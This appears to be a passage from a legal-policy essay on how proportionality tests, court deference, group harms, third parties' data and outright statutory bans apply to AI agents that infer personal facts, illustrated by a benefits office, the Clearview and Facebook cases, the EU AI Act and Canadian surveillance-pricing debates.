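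The benefits office can deliberately add the opposing side that a court case would have. Before anyone approves an inference, a person outside the project could argue the case for the claimants, with access to the test results and the rejected options. An independent body would then decide and publish its reasons. Earlier decisions should count as precedents, so that a claimant can ask why the office refused one inference and allowed a similar one. A person paid to challenge the office may still be too reluctant to criticise it. The long concealment of CSIS's data retention also shows that even a judge can miss a problem if only one side supplies the facts. The office should therefore let claimants' organisations submit arguments too.

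### Latitude that a company has not earned

Courts often defer to legislatures on difficult factual and political questions. Voters can remove a government whose judgment they dislike, and lawmakers have to reconcile more interests than any single lawsuit presents. This deference is partly why courts upheld the British ban on political advertising and Alberta's photograph requirement.

The reason for these rulings does not apply to a company that cites them in support of its agent, because nobody elected its managers to decide how much privacy its customers should give up. The company may know more than a judge about its data and costs, and that knowledge deserves weight in judging how many cases a tool finds, but it has no special knowledge of how much privacy those cases are worth.

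In the Clearview litigation, judges deferred to the regulator. The first court in British Columbia asked whether the commissioner had reached reasonable conclusions about the purpose and the risk of harm. A company that expects a court to defer to it as it would to a parliament may therefore find that the court defers to the regulator instead.

If a measure failed even though the court was deferential, that is a strong warning to a company planning something equally intrusive, while a ruling that upheld a measure because of deference is weak support for the company's plan. The comparison needs some care because a company usually cannot arrest anyone, so a similar analysis may have milder consequences when a company carries it out.

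The benefits office is in between. It carries out a public task under a statute, but a legislature that told it to pay benefits correctly has not approved an agent that reads water meters. If the office wants more latitude, it should ask for a law that names the data sources the agent may use and the inferences it may draw. The Dutch parliament had passed a law for SyRI and the judges still struck it down, so explicit approval would help the office but not guarantee that a court would accept the agent.

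### Groups and other people's data

The balancing step usually compares a public gain with the harm to one person's right, so a small harm to each of many people can look acceptable even if they all belong to the same group. Option D's false flags, for example, may fall mostly on claimants who share a home with another adult. Having to answer an awkward question seems a modest burden for each of them. But as a group, they learn that the office treats living with someone else as a sign of dishonesty, and some may give up a cheaper shared flat to avoid suspicion.

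Equality law partly answers this objection because it compares groups. Ontario's rule that a man and a woman became spouses as soon as they moved in together failed on equality grounds. But equality law mainly protects characteristics such as sex, religion and disability, and an agent can create a group that no statute mentions, such as people who use little water at weekends. The office should check the error rates for any group that the agent's criteria create, and count a concentration of errors in one group as a harm in the balancing step even if each error is minor.

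Other people's data causes a different problem when someone uses an agent for private purposes. The Facebook case began with an app called "thisisyourdigitallife". According to CIPPIC, only 272 Canadians installed it, but Facebook estimated that it may have disclosed the data of more than 600,000, or over 2,200 people for each installation. The people who installed the app could agree for themselves, but not for the friends whose data came with theirs.

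A personal assistant that reads someone's messages is in a similar position. It may infer from them that a friend is ill or that a sister is leaving her husband. The user benefits from these inferences, but the risk falls on the friend or sister. The Canadian bill would not apply to people who use information solely for personal or domestic purposes, so neither could rely on it against the user. The bill could still apply to the company behind the assistant if it uses the information commercially.

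The test can include these people if whoever applies it treats each of them as having a separate right, as the German court did with everyone in the police data. But a friend does not know about the assistant, and a company cannot ask every contact. A sensible default would let the assistant use what a friend wrote to answer that friend, but not store conclusions about the friend or pass them to anyone else. A user could then ask the assistant to suggest a time to call their sister, but not to work out whether she is pregnant.

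### Banning some inferences outright

A ban avoids several of these problems. If a law forbids an inference, the company does not weigh its own interest, claim latitude or wait for a complaint. The ban also stays the same when a better model makes the inference more accurate.

The European Union has chosen this approach for a few practices. Since February 2025, its AI Act has prohibited AI systems that infer emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. It also prohibits systems that use biometric data to infer traits such as religion, political opinions or sexual orientation, with narrow exceptions. The Act also bans AI systems that build or expand facial recognition databases by indiscriminately scraping images from the internet, as Clearview does. Canada applied a general test to Clearview instead, and the appeal in British Columbia ended more than four years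 after the commissioner's order.

But the test could be applied to Clearview even though no one had foreseen its business, while a ban covers only the practices it describes. An agent that infers someone's religion from their written posts does not use biometric data, so the European ban on biometric inference does not cover it, though other rules may. If lawmakers widen a ban, it will also catch harmless uses, so they will need exceptions. Applying those exceptions brings back questions much like those of necessity, such as whether safety really requires a company to monitor its drivers' emotions.

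Canada is debating the same choice for surveillance pricing, where a company sets each customer's price using what it knows or infers about them. Stan (2026), in *Canada proposes privacy overhaul that would curb surveillance pricing*, reports that the responsible minister prefers to weigh the harms and benefits rather than ban the practice, and that the bill does not name it. According to Global News' *Canadians should be warned when targeted by surveillance pricing*, the Privacy Commissioner told a parliamentary committee in November 2026 that he would write guidance on how the current law applies to it. At least at first, shops will then have to judge whether their own prices are acceptable. A ban would be clearer for customers, but someone would have to decide whether it covers student discounts.

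A state that imposes a ban also has to justify it, since companies and individuals have rights too. The Alberta court that ruled against Clearview's purpose also found that the province's consent rules restricted free expression too broadly, because they affected ordinary search engines. In a case about a different technology, France's Constitutional Council on 14 August 2026 struck down the core of a law restricting young people's use of social media. Canadian Privacy Law Blog's *Why Bill C-34's Social Media Ban for Kids Is Unconstitutional* (2026) predicts that a similar Canadian proposal will fail the minimal impairment test because it is too blunt. A legal ban therefore moves proportionality review from the company to the legislature. Opponents can speak before the vote, and judges can review the resulting law.

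An organisation can restrict its own agent much more freely, because it does not need a constitutional reason to know less about people. A ban makes sense when the organisation cannot imagine needing the inference and a reviewer could recognise it in a letter or note. The benefits office can ban guesses about pregnancy, religion and honesty on this basis. It cannot ban every inference about partners, because the law makes the benefit depend on them, so it still has to answer the four questions for those inferences.
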